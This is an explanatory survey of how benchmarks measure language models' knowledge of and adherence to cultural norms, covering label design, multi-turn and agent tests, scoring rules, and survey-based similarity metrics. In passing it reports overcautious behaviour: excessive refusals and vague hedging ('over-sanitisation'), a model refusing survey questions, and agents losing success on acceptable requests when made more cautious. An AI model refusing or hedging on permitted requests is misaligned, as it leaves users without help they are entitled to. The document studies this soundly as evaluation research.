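
A J of 0.10 is poor. On average, the models called about 550 of the 797 Neutral stories irrelevant, but also about 1,070 of the 1,818 others. Only about a third of the stories they called irrelevant were Neutral. Picking stories at random would have done almost as well, because 30% of the set is Neutral.

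### Scoring applicability and conformity separately

Singh and colleagues had more success with two separate questions. For the applicability question, they asked the model only whether the rule applied to the character's action, and told it not to judge whether the action was acceptable. When the prompt gave only the country, they asked whether "that country's norms" applied. For the conformity question, they asked whether the action was acceptable and allowed only Yes or No. They scored the conformity question only on the 1,818 stories to which the rule applies.

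| Mean J across the seven models | Rule | Value and country | Country alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| Conformity | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |

When given only the country, the models did barely better than chance at judging applicability but still judged conformity fairly well. The original question combines the two, so its score mostly reflects conformity and doesn't show the weakness in applicability.

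Singh and colleagues attribute the applicability result mainly to the missing rule, and the case for this is strong. Peru's norms surely bear on how Maria treats her host. A model that answers this way has answered sensibly, but the answer key marks it wrong because of the rule about clothes. The 0.045 is therefore poor evidence that models cannot identify which norms apply. The 0.629 is better evidence, because the models were shown the rule they were judging.

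The conformity average also hides large differences between models. Given only the country, Gemini had a J of 0.878 and Ministral-3B, the smallest model, had 0.098. Ministral rejected about 90% of the acceptable actions, while Gemma-4B accepted about half of the violations. A developer would want to know which error a model makes, because the first produces needless warnings and the second lets users cause offence.

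Separate questions help only if models answer each one independently. In another story, Alice agrees to meet a friend at a set time and arrives ten minutes late. The rule is to arrive at the agreed time, so it clearly applies, and Alice has broken it. A model that confuses whether a rule applies with whether it was followed might answer that the rule does not apply because Alice was late.

The audit checks for this with a *conflation gap*, the rate at which a model calls the rule irrelevant in No stories minus the rate in Yes stories. The rule applies equally to both kinds of story, so the gap should be close to zero.

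The five small models had a mean gap of 37.8 percentage points when given the rule and 23.3 points when given the value and country. Ministral-3B's gap with the rule was 60.4 points. The two frontier models had a mean gap of −0.6 points with the rule and −1.6 points with the value and country, and neither gap was statistically significant for either model.

The small models' mean gap shrank to 2.2 points when they were given only the country, but this did not indicate improvement. Ministral-3B, for example, called the country's norms irrelevant for 99% of the stories to which they applied, which left almost no room for a difference between Yes and No stories. A small gap is reassuring only if the model gives both answers reasonably often.

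Making a model explain itself may help. Gemma-4B's gap with the rule shown fell from 56.0 to 15.2 points when it wrote a short rationale before answering, although that run also used different software. Singh and colleagues suspect that small models have trouble representing the two questions separately. They call this suggestive because the small and frontier models differ in training as well as size, and the comparison includes only two frontier models.

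The audit is also limited to one benchmark, so its findings may not carry over to others. The team did not ask people to relabel the stories, and there is no human baseline for the country alone. The audit can therefore show that the prompt leaves out information the label depends on, but not how far models fall short of people who know the country. If nearly all Peruvians who read Maria's story chose Yes, or nearly all chose No, the Neutral label would be hard to defend. If they were split, the story would need a different kind of scoring.

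### How the problem spreads to other tests

People who reuse a dataset can inherit its labels without noticing how they were made. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of several kinds of "awareness" in language models, uses 150 stories from NormAd-Eti to measure understanding of cultural norms. Li, Xu and colleagues give models only the country, which they describe as the most challenging setting, and keep "Neither" undefined.

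To make the test harder, Li and colleagues also dropped every question that three baseline models all answered correctly. Models almost never get Neutral stories right when given only the country, so this step would tend to keep those stories and discard easier Yes and No ones. An earlier check for ambiguous or mislabelled items may have removed some of the Neutral stories. Models beat random guessing by an average of only 44% on these questions, compared with 161% on questions about what other people believe. Some of that difference may come from the labels rather than a lack of social awareness.

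*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) cites the etiquette stories among its evidence that naming a country does not ensure accurate cultural alignment. The audit supports a narrower claim, that a country name was often not enough for GPT-5.6 to recognise a violation but usually was for Gemini.

Borah and colleagues took situations and norms for their scenarios from NormAd-Eti but dropped its three answer options, so their test does not depend on what "Neither" means.

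### The effect of the answer format

Even with sound labels, the question format can change the score a lot. *CultureForest* (2026), another benchmark based on the Cultural Atlas, describes a situation and four possible actions, only one of which respects all three of the norms involved. Leading models all scored above 90% when they had to pick the best action, but between 25% and 53% when they had to judge each action separately as appropriate or not and get all four right.

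Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that judged each action correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only about 52% of the time. Guessing also succeeds less often, one time in 16 in the second format compared with one in four in the first. But the first format also lets a model compare the actions and choose the least bad one, without deciding whether any is acceptable on its own. A user who describes one plan and asks whether it is polite gives the model no other plans to compare it with.

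The format can even reverse the kind of mistake that models appear to make. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) labels 3,323 norms as either universal, like the ban on torture, or specific to a culture. This distinction is related to applicability because it concerns whom a norm binds. At least two of three annotators had to agree on each label. When two other people relabelled 100 norms from scratch, their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

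When Liang and colleagues asked 21 models to classify each norm, the main error was treating universal norms as local. GPT-4.1 did this for 70% of the universal norms, while no model treated more than 8% of the specific norms as universal. When the team asked about one country at a time, the pattern reversed. Models rarely tied a universal norm to a particular country, but Llama 4 Maverick applied 33% of the specific norms to a country other than the listed source. A designer's conclusion about which error to fix would therefore have depended on the format.

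Some of those extensions may not be errors. The benchmark gives the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice as an example of a specific norm, but Japan has the same taboo. If the answer key lists only China, the benchmark marks a correct "yes" for Japan as wrong.

### Writing better items

A writer of closed questions should start by labelling applicability and conformity separately. For Michael's story, the writer would record that the Egyptian rule about leftovers applies and that Michael broke it. For Maria's story with the rule about clothes, the writer would record that the rule does not apply and leave the conformity label blank. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately, with the conflation gap beside them.

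The prompt should define every option in the same terms as the labels. If "Neither" means that the rule is irrelevant, "The rule does not apply to this action" is a better option. A prompt that also allows for divided opinion needs a separate option for it, because a country where people disagree about leftovers is different from one where nobody has a view. Testing a vague version of the definitions, as the audit did, can also help show whether models are applying the definitions or just choosing a certain answer more often.

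People should then take the test under the same conditions as the models, including the hardest one. For the country-only version of NormAd-Eti, that would mean recruiting people from each country to answer stories about it. The earlier study by Rao and colleagues used three people and 12 stories per country. Covering all 75 countries at that rate would require 225 people and 900 stories. A test writer who cannot afford this could start with a few countries and limit any claims about human performance to those.

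Finally, the writer should check that each label is correct for what the prompt shows. A rule borrowed from another culture can make a story Neutral when the prompt includes that rule. When the prompt leaves it out, "Neutral" has to mean that no norm in the named country applies to the action, and only people who know the country can confirm that. If they can't confirm it, the writer should leave Neutral stories out of the country-only version.

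The check has to be repeated after any revision. The corrected release of NormAd-Eti contains 219 rewritten Neutral stories. A keyword search by Singh and colleagues flagged 10 of the new versions as possibly giving away whether the action was acceptable, compared with one of the old versions. Removing them made little difference to the results.

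## Testing norm adherence in conversations and tasks

A fixed-answer question about Michael's plate tests how a model judges conduct rather than how it behaves. The model is given the action to judge, a signal that a norm is at stake and only three possible answers. Someone going to dinner in Cairo is more likely to ask what to bring or request a thank-you message for the host. The model then has to detect that a norm applies, decide whether to mention it, and write something useful that does not lead the user into a blunder.

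An open-ended test is closer to this situation, but it has no simple answer key. The designer has to decide which norms apply to each request, what counts as breaking one, and how to score a reply that avoids the subject.

### Closed and open formats

Removing the answer options can change how well a model seems to know a culture. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) compares models' answers with and without fixed options, using the World Values Survey and Hofstede's cultural dimensions. Models aligned better with the cultures when they did not have to choose an option. Changing only the order of the options also made their answers inconsistent.

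Models can do worse on open questions in some respects, though. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same cultural questions in eight languages. For Gemma 2 27B, agreement between languages was 0.581 with answer options and 0.237 without, on a scale where 0 is chance. The scale corrects for answers matching by luck more often when there are few options.

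A low score on open questions is also hard to interpret. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury point out in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that writing an answer is harder than recognising one, because there are many more possible answers. A model may therefore do badly because of the task rather than a cultural bias. One way to separate the two is to ask the same question in both open and multiple-choice form. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) does this with 296 questions, and people scored the open answers to a sample of 59. Comparing the two forms shows whether a model that picks the right option can also explain the custom without seeing the options.

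### The Cultural Compass pipeline

Cheng and colleagues built a method for scoring free-form replies. It first describes each norm along six dimensions. One example is a Canadian norm against discussing personal wealth, relationships or politics unless invited to.

| Dimension | What it records | The Canadian norm |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural context | The society in which the norm holds | Canada |
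| Situational context | Whether it holds generally or only in certain situations | Personal conversations |
| Interactional context | Whether it holds between people, between a person and an AI, or both | Both |
| Domain of conduct | Whether it concerns behaviour, belief or language | Language |
| Mode of articulation | Whether its wording commands or describes | Both |
| Basis of adherence | Whether law or informal expectation supports it | Informal expectation |

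Some of these labels are debatable. The same set of examples includes a rule from Singapore that one "must always" address the eldest in the household politely, and Cheng and colleagues label its wording descriptive. They leave the basis of adherence out of their evaluation because evaluating it would require a legal assessment.

Scoring depends most on the interactional context, which is whether people are interacting with each other or with the AI. A chatbot can break the Canadian norm against asking about salary by encouraging a user to ask a new colleague what they earn, or by asking the user the same question. Even where a norm covers both kinds of interaction, people may expect more deference from an AI than from another person.

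For each norm, a model generates 40 test prompts. They cover every combination of four kinds of user request (for a recommendation, a perspective, a piece of writing or an explanation) and five scenarios, each written once with the country named and once without. Two scenarios concern norms between people. The user challenges the norm in one and makes a request that calls for awareness of it in the other. Two more concern the AI's own conduct. The AI is tempted to break a norm in one and required to uphold a norm in the other. The fifth scenario is a control in which the norm is irrelevant.

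The first model judge is given the prompt and a list of candidate norms, and selects the relevant ones or answers that none apply. It does this separately for norms between people and norms for the AI. The violation judge then checks the reply against only the selected norms, so it doesn't check for violations of any norm the first judge missed.

For norms between people, the violation judge uses a lenient standard: a reply is a violation only if it encourages, validates or justifies breaking the norm. Suppose a user mentions that they plan to eat everything on their plate at a friend's house in Cairo and asks for a thank-you message. A model that praises the plan commits a violation, but one that writes the message and ignores the plan does not, even though a warning would have helped the user.

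Cheng and colleagues demonstrated the pipeline with the norms from NormAd. They did not need its Yes, No and Neither labels, so the problem with "Neither" does not directly affect the pipeline.

| Violation rate | Between people, country unnamed | Between people, country named | User and AI, country unnamed | User and AI, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
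| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

All three models broke norms less often for Western countries such as Sweden and New Zealand than for China or South Korea. These figures date from May and June 2025, and developers have since replaced the models. Cheng and colleagues collected one reply to each prompt and did not check the judgements with human experts, so small differences, such as Claude's rise from 4% to 7% when the prompt named the country, may mean little. The rates also do not estimate how often users encounter violations, because the researchers designed many of the prompts to provoke them.

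### Conversations over several turns

Each Cultural Compass prompt gets one reply. In a longer conversation, a tester can see whether a model uses what it knows before anyone reminds it. *SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,060 scenarios covering 60 countries. In each, the model under test plays one character and another model plays a companion who makes trouble.

The companion first proposes something that could offend a third character, which tests the model's *awareness*. It then hints that the proposal may be inappropriate, which tests *knowledge*. Finally, it raises a matter of values, which tests whether the model knows those values and whether it reaches its goal without causing conflict (*behaviour*).

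In one scenario, GPT-4o plays Kim, a Japanese student choosing a gift for a Japanese friend. The companion suggests lilies, and GPT-4o calls this a great idea. GPT-4o mentions that lilies can be associated with funerals only after the companion asks whether they suit someone from Japan. It then proposes cherry blossoms or a bonsai instead.

Across all scenarios, GPT-4o showed knowledge of local customs in 61% of cases and awareness in 45%. Wu and colleagues conclude that there is a significant gap between models' knowledge and their application of it. However, GPT-4.1 scored higher on awareness (69%) than on knowledge (58%), as did Llama 3.1 70B. A response can be cautious without showing knowledge of the specific custom. Llama 3 70B, for example, avoided giving chrysanthemums to a Dutch person because of their link with death in China, apparently without any knowledge of their similar meaning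 in the Netherlands.

A more serious problem is that the paper defines the behaviour scores in two incompatible ways. In the main text, a 2 means that the model respected the norms but failed at its task, and a 1 means that it pursued the task and ignored the norms. The instructions to the model judge reverse these meanings. GPT-4.1 scored 3, the maximum, in 58% of conversations and 1 in 42%. If the judge followed its instructions, the model respected the norms but failed at its task in that 42%, and the results do not show that it often violated norms it could recognise.

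The values in the scenarios raise the question of bad norms again. Wu and colleagues chose survey statements that over 80% of respondents in a country agreed with. One is that people would not want neighbours who have AIDS. The judge gives full marks for behaviour only if the model acts fully in line with the value, so a model could lose marks for defending such a neighbour.

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a more ordinary situation, in which a user wants practical help and reveals the relevant facts gradually. It covers 58 groups in ten regions of East and Southeast Asia. A model plays the user over three to five stages, and the assistant receives only the conversation. A judge scores the assistant against a hidden list of taboos and success criteria.

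In one example, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a wedding tea ceremony at a hotel. He asks what to get in writing, then says that he will bring ritual items and wants a clause permitting them. After the assistant drafts the clause, he mentions incense for the first time and complains that the assistant overlooked fire safety. Burning incense indoors at a hotel banquet was on the hidden list of taboos. The judge gave the assistant 5 out of 5 for helpfulness, although an attentive assistant might have asked what the ritual items were before drafting anything.

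Tan and colleagues tested 18 models on 14,610 conversations each, half in English and half in the user's language. They call a conversation *clean* if the assistant avoids everything on the hidden list. The average clean rate was 81.2%, with a range from 68.4% for Mistral Small to 91.0% for GPT-5.4. The list also includes general hazards, such as recommending bribery or ignoring fire rules, so the clean rate does not measure only norm adherence.

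A clean conversation may also be unhelpful. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest helpfulness score, 2.77 out of 5, but its clean rate was 80.1%, compared with 75.1% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which scored 3.52 for helpfulness. GPT-5 mini ranked first for overall quality of assistance, but it also played the user and served as the judge. Tan and colleagues compared its judgements with those of 42 people, but they used conversations in which the assistant had been shown the guidance that is hidden from it in the actual test.

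### Agents that act on a request

An *agent* carries out tasks, such as browsing a shop's website and choosing a product, so its mistakes have more direct consequences than bad advice. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on shopping sites and discussion forums against norms from 17 countries. In one task, a user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. The gift is considered bad luck because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for seeing someone off at the end of life.

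GPT-4o recognised the problem in 18% of such shopping requests and 57% of forum requests when used as a chatbot, but in only about 8% of each when used as an agent. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents focus on extracting keywords for the task and miss the cultural context.

The agents' instructions probably contributed too. They included two examples without any cultural difficulty, and told the agent to answer "N/A" if a task was impossible, without explaining what that meant. Qiu and colleagues then used culturally sensitive examples and told the agent to explain itself when a request broke a norm. GPT-4o's recognition rate rose to 26% for shopping and 51% for forums. Greater caution also made some models less successful with acceptable requests. For shopping, GPT-4's success rate fell from 91% to 72%, although GPT-4o's fell only from 90% to 86%.

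In another experiment, the user asked for a gift without specifying a clock, but the website sold only loudly ticking clocks. Qiu and colleagues counted a violation if the agent chose a clock, but not if it looked for more information or stopped. GPT-4o had a violation rate of 46% on the shopping tasks. GPT-3.5's rate was 25%, which fell to 7% after further training on 10,000 examples about culture.

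The 7% may reflect the trained models' weakness as agents as well as the effect of the training. When Qiu and colleagues read these models' harmless responses, they found that the agents often searched for a phrase from the request without considering whether it would help, or stopped too early. On general web tasks, this version of GPT-3.5 succeeded only 3.3% of the time. An agent that rarely completes a purchase has few chances to buy the wrong gift, so the scoring rule favours weak agents. All these models are old, but the same rule would still favour a weak agent today.

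### What to divide by

A violation rate depends on which replies the scorer counts. A hypothetical test has 25 norms with 40 prompts each, as in the Cultural Compass. One scenario in five is a control, so a norm applies to 800 of the 1,000 prompts. On those 800, model A commits 80 violations and refuses or hedges 120 times. Model B commits 100 violations and refuses or hedges 20 times. Neither model breaks a norm on the control prompts.

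| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations among all 1,000 replies | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Violations among the 800 replies to which a norm applies | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Violations after removing refusals and hedges from the 800 | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Violations, refusals and hedges among the 800 | 25.0% | 15.0% |

Model A does better under three of these rules and worse under the last, although the replies are the same. Someone who saw only "8%" for one model and "15%" for the other could not compare them fairly.

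Cheng and colleagues do not specify whether their rates include the control prompts. It would be better to report those prompts separately, because they can reveal a different fault. A model that warns a user about table manners when asked about train times has raised the norm where it does not apply, though it has not broken it.

Researchers also disagree about how to score refusals and hedges. A refusal would normally pass the Cultural Compass violation judge, and Qiu and colleagues count an agent that stops as harmless. *AlignCultura* (2026) counts excessive refusals as failures, along with hedging so vague that it removes the cultural content. It calls these failures *over-sanitisation* and finds them in 20.3% of replies from a Qwen model.

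Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, go further and give no credit for silence. Their judge counts the claims about norms in each reply i, written nᵢ, and how many of those match a reference list, written mᵢ. For N replies,

Coverage = the number of replies with mᵢ > 0, divided by N

Faithfulness = the average over all N replies of mᵢ / max(nᵢ, 1)

A reply with one matching claim out of four adds 1 to the coverage count but only 0.25 to the faithfulness sum. A reply that mentions no norms adds 0 to both, so a refusal that passes the Cultural Compass test fails here. This rule suits requests where the user needs to know about a norm, but it would penalize a tactful message that follows the norm without explaining it.

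One system can also score higher than another on coverage but lower on faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues had one model list the relevant norms and a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, write the reply. Coverage was 52.4% when the small model worked alone and 84.3% when it used norms from Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in identifying the norms rather than writing about them. With norms from a smaller model that Zhang and colleagues had trained to list them, coverage was lower, at 76.8%, but faithfulness was higher, at 53.2% compared with 49.4% for Claude Opus 5.5's norms.

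Conditional rates need similar care. Qiu and colleagues found that when GPT-4o acted as a shopping agent, 25% of its replies that recognised a norm also guided the user towards suitable behaviour. But it recognised the norm in only 7.9% of requests, so it did both in about 2%. A scorer can avoid most of these misunderstandings by publishing the number of replies in each category, including violations, refusals, hedges and requests for clarification, and putting the control prompts in a separate table.

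### When the user's culture is unstated

Half of the Cultural Compass prompts don't name a country. If a user asks whether to finish the food at a friend's house, a judge that applies the Egyptian norm marks the model down for not knowing the country, which the prompt left out. The answer key for Maria's story had the same problem. A fair test needs either prompts with enough clues to identify the country or a scoring rule that allows the model to ask which country it is.

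Models are often good at inferring a user's country from clues, but less reliable at adapting their answers to it. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) planted hints in conversations, such as a French telephone number or a purchase from the French shop Fnac. The best model in each family they tested identified the country about 80% of the time from one hint and almost always from two. The models were much less reliable at using that country's units of temperature, distance or currency in their answers. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap.

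That instruction is fairly safe for units, which are standard within a country, but riskier for norms. A French telephone number shows where somebody has a phone, but not whether they drink wine or how they address their grandparents. Miao and colleagues also warn that adapting too much to a user's presumed culture can perpetuate stereotypes and ignore people who belong to two cultures.

Names are a particularly weak basis for guessing a user's culture, since someone called Kim may have grown up in Toronto. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which models tied names to specific cultural attributes, with strong biases towards some cultures, including Korean, Indian and Russian. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the choice of clue can also affect the result of an evaluation, so a test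 that uses only names may not predict how models respond when users state where they are from.

The language a user writes in narrows down which country they are from, but often leaves several possibilities. For example, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* could use the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia. A model that assumes Saudi norms whenever a user writes in Arabic will mislead many Algerians.

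A model that refuses to guess still has to write something, so refusing does not make it neutral. The usual worry is that it will assume American norms. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, had GPT-4o rate norms first with no culture specified and then as a person from the United States, China, India or Iran. Its default ratings were closest to its American ones. However, this compares the model only with its own idea of an American. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compares default ratings with surveys of real people and does not find them distinctively close to American responses. The default may also depend on the subject. When Miao and colleagues gave no clues, models guessed the United States most often but mostly answered in metric units.

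When a prompt doesn't state the culture, the best response depends on how much the answer varies between cultures and how serious a mistake would be. For an oven temperature, the model can give both Celsius and Fahrenheit. For the dinner, it can ask where the friend lives. If the user only wants a short thank-you message, a question about their background would be intrusive, and a plain, polite draft will usually do.

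A tester can check whether a model makes bad guesses about a user's culture by sending the same request under different names. If the advice on table manners changes when "Emma" becomes "Fatima", the model is using the name as a proxy for culture. The tester can then add that the dinner is in Cairo. The advice should now change, and in the same way for both users.

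## Comparing model answers with the answers populations give

Scoring a conversation requires someone to choose which norms to include. Opinion surveys avoid that choice because pollsters have already asked people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work and politics. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and measure how far its answers are from each country's. The comparison can use the whole distribution of responses, which preserves disagreement within a country. But surveys record opinions rather than conduct, so a model could match Egyptian opinion on the importance of God and still give bad advice about how to behave at a dinner in Cairo.

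### From a questionnaire to a similarity score

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset for comparing model answers with those populations give. Its 2,556 multiple-choice questions come from Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. One question is whether employers should favour local people over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

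For each question, Durmus and colleagues recorded the probability that a model assigned to each answer and the share of each country's respondents who chose it. They then compared the two distributions and averaged the similarity over all the questions. Researchers who cannot see a model's probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers.

A common way to compare two distributions is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. If P is the country's distribution, Q is the model's and M is the average of the two, then

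JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ).

The sum runs over the answer options. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly M describes P. The result is 0 bits if the country and the model answer identically, and 1 bit if they have no answer in common.

The *Jensen-Shannon distance* is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. GlobalOpinionQA's similarity score is 1 minus this distance. Durmus and colleagues do not print the formula, but *CultureBank* (2024), which adopted their settings, writes it with the square root. Other researchers omit the root, as in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), so readers have to check which version each paper uses before comparing scores.

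Suppose 60% of people in a country consider an action acceptable and 40% do not, while a model always answers "acceptable". The model has chosen the majority label, so its majority accuracy is 100%. The average distribution M is 80% to 20%, which gives

KL(P, M) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.151

KL(Q, M) = log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.322

JSD(P, Q) ≈ (0.151 + 0.322) / 2 ≈ 0.24 bits.

The distance is the square root of this, about 0.49, so the similarity is only 0.51. Other models would get very different scores on the same question.

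| Model's answers | Majority accuracy | Divergence (bits) | Similarity (1 − distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "acceptable" | 100% | 0.236 | 0.51 |
| "Acceptable" half the time | Tie | 0.007 | 0.91 |
| "Acceptable" 40% of the time | 0% | 0.029 | 0.83 |

The model in the last row misidentifies the majority's answer but scores far higher on similarity than the model that always gives the majority's answer. A model that answers at random scores higher still. High similarity on divided questions is therefore weak evidence that a model knows anything about the country, and researchers should report the score that random answers would get.

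The Jensen-Shannon measures also ignore the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "agree strongly", a model that always answers "agree" gets the same score as one that always answers "disagree strongly". Some researchers use measures that account for order, such as the average squared difference between scores. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.47 between that measure and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the choice of measure can change which model looks closest to a country.

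Durmus and colleagues tested one model, trained by Anthropic. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not make its answers more similar to those of Russians. The model's answers were also much less varied than people's. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

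### When a close match is an accident

Many researchers use Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, a set of 24 questions such as how important it is to have a boss one can respect. The answers produce scores on six dimensions, including individualism and tolerance of uncertainty. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, told ten models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries and asked the questions in 20 languages.

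The simulated countries scored close together, near the middle of almost every dimension, although the real countries' scores were spread out. India was the best match when measured by the simple difference between simulated and real scores. But India's real scores are close to the global average, so Sukiennik and colleagues call this match "merely incidental". A model that used no information about any country and gave each one a score of 50 would be off by 2 for a country at 52 and by 35 for a country at 85.

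To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divide a deviation from the global average by the model's error. They describe this as the model's deviation, but their printed formula uses the real country's. Under that formula, a model that gives the global average for every country scores 1, because its error equals the country's deviation. The United States scored 1.99, and Germany, Japan, India and Spain scored between 1.02 and 1.13. The other 15 countries scored below 1, with Bangladesh lowest at 0.59. If they used the printed formula, the models would have done better on those 15 countries by giving the global average.

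A model that cautiously chooses middle answers can also match people by accident. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models' answers with those of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. For each question, they divided the gap between the model's answer and the respondent's by the number of answer options and subtracted the result from 1. On a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 cannot score below 0.6 with any respondent, while a model that answers 5 scores 0.2 with a person who answers 1. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.745, compared with 0.581 for GPT-5.5, but it was also one of two models that tended to choose the midpoint, so the scoring rule may explain part of its lead.

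### Three assumptions that often fail

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the most thorough challenge to these comparisons. It tests GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large for three properties that researchers often assume. *Stability* means that a model's apparent culture stays the same when the test changes in ways that should not matter. *Extrapolability* means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. *Steerability* means that a prompt can make a model represent a chosen culture.

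Khan and colleagues tested the stability of models' answers to 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, each with a four-point scale. They reversed the order of the options, or changed whether the model had to reply with a number or the option's text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who listed "very important" last instead of first could therefore have concluded that the model resembled a different country.

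Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that the models did not state directly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. They varied the number of points on the scale, whether the model rated letters together or separately, whether it gave reasons, and whether it played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Of the 24 combinations of dimension and change, 14 produced a statistically significant shift. Asking for reasons produced the largest shift, in preferences between long-term and short-term orientation, but barely changed preferences about hierarchy.

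To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's questions as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries using all six dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions produced the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, the agreement was close to chance, both for the models' answers and for real survey data. This is a good reason not to judge a model's culture from a few topics, but the problem isn't specific to models. Each model also answered for a different set of 13 countries, so differences between models may have affected the groups.

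Khan and colleagues tested steerability by measuring how far models' answers were from people's when a prompt told the models to represent a particular country. With a prompt adapted from earlier research, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between one country's people and another's. An automatically optimised prompt with worked examples reduced the ratio to 1.94. The best single model still had ratios of 5.66 with the first prompt and 1.38 with the second. They conclude that people from a different country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to represent it.

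The ratios probably exaggerate the failure, though. GlobalOpinionQA records how each country's respondents divided, so the human figures are presumably averages, while a model picks one option. Suppose that 55% of people say yes to a question in one country and 65% in another. If yes is scored as 1 and no as 0, the averages are only 0.10 apart, but any individual's answer is at least 0.35 from both, so a real citizen could fail this test as well. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 also shows that the prompt makes a great difference.

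### The neutral option

Khan and colleagues then re-examined a well-known result about how models value human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another. They used its choices to calculate "exchange rates" between lives, in which American lives counted for less than Chinese ones and Chinese lives for less than Pakistani ones.

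When Khan's team used a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some of the 11 countries over others. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in 100% of the comparisons, and every country received the same score.

This shows that the ranking depends on forcing a choice. The ranking may still be meaningful, because a model could have learned to call all lives equal yet favour some countries when it has to choose. A hospital that used a model to allocate scarce supplies would need to test the model on that decision directly.

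Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they ran a limited set of experiments and that the three properties may hold in particular circumstances. They say that their results do not make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers preregister their methods, as many social scientists do, and try to disprove their own results before publishing them.

### Newer models

In 2026, other researchers repeated parts of this work. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten questions that political scientists use to place countries on a map of values. One axis of the map runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated

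noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompt wordings) / variation between models,

with each kind of variation measured as a standard deviation. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between countries. But it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

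The ratio's "signal" is how much the models differ from one another. If all 12 gave the same steady answer, the signal would be zero, even if that answer was far from every country's. The ratio can show that a ranking of models is unreliable, but it can't detect an unreliable measurement of how far a model's answers are from Egypt's. Nine of the 12 models were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

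Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded the threshold on only one of the ten questions, compared with six for GPT-4o. But when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude changed its original answer under 25 of 29 alternative prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad could not vary Claude's random seed, so its measured variation between runs was zero.

The broad Western tilt held up much better than the exact positions. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell on the self-expression side, including those from China. They could not place the other two because Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under each of 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. These questions are among those that best distinguish countries, so leaving them out makes the comparison less informative.

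Offering a neutral option also still affects the answers models give. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models chose "equal preference" or "depends" for 48% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences when those answers were allowed. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a study of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found that prompt details that should be irrelevant still changed the predictions, and that using more capable models did not solve the problem.

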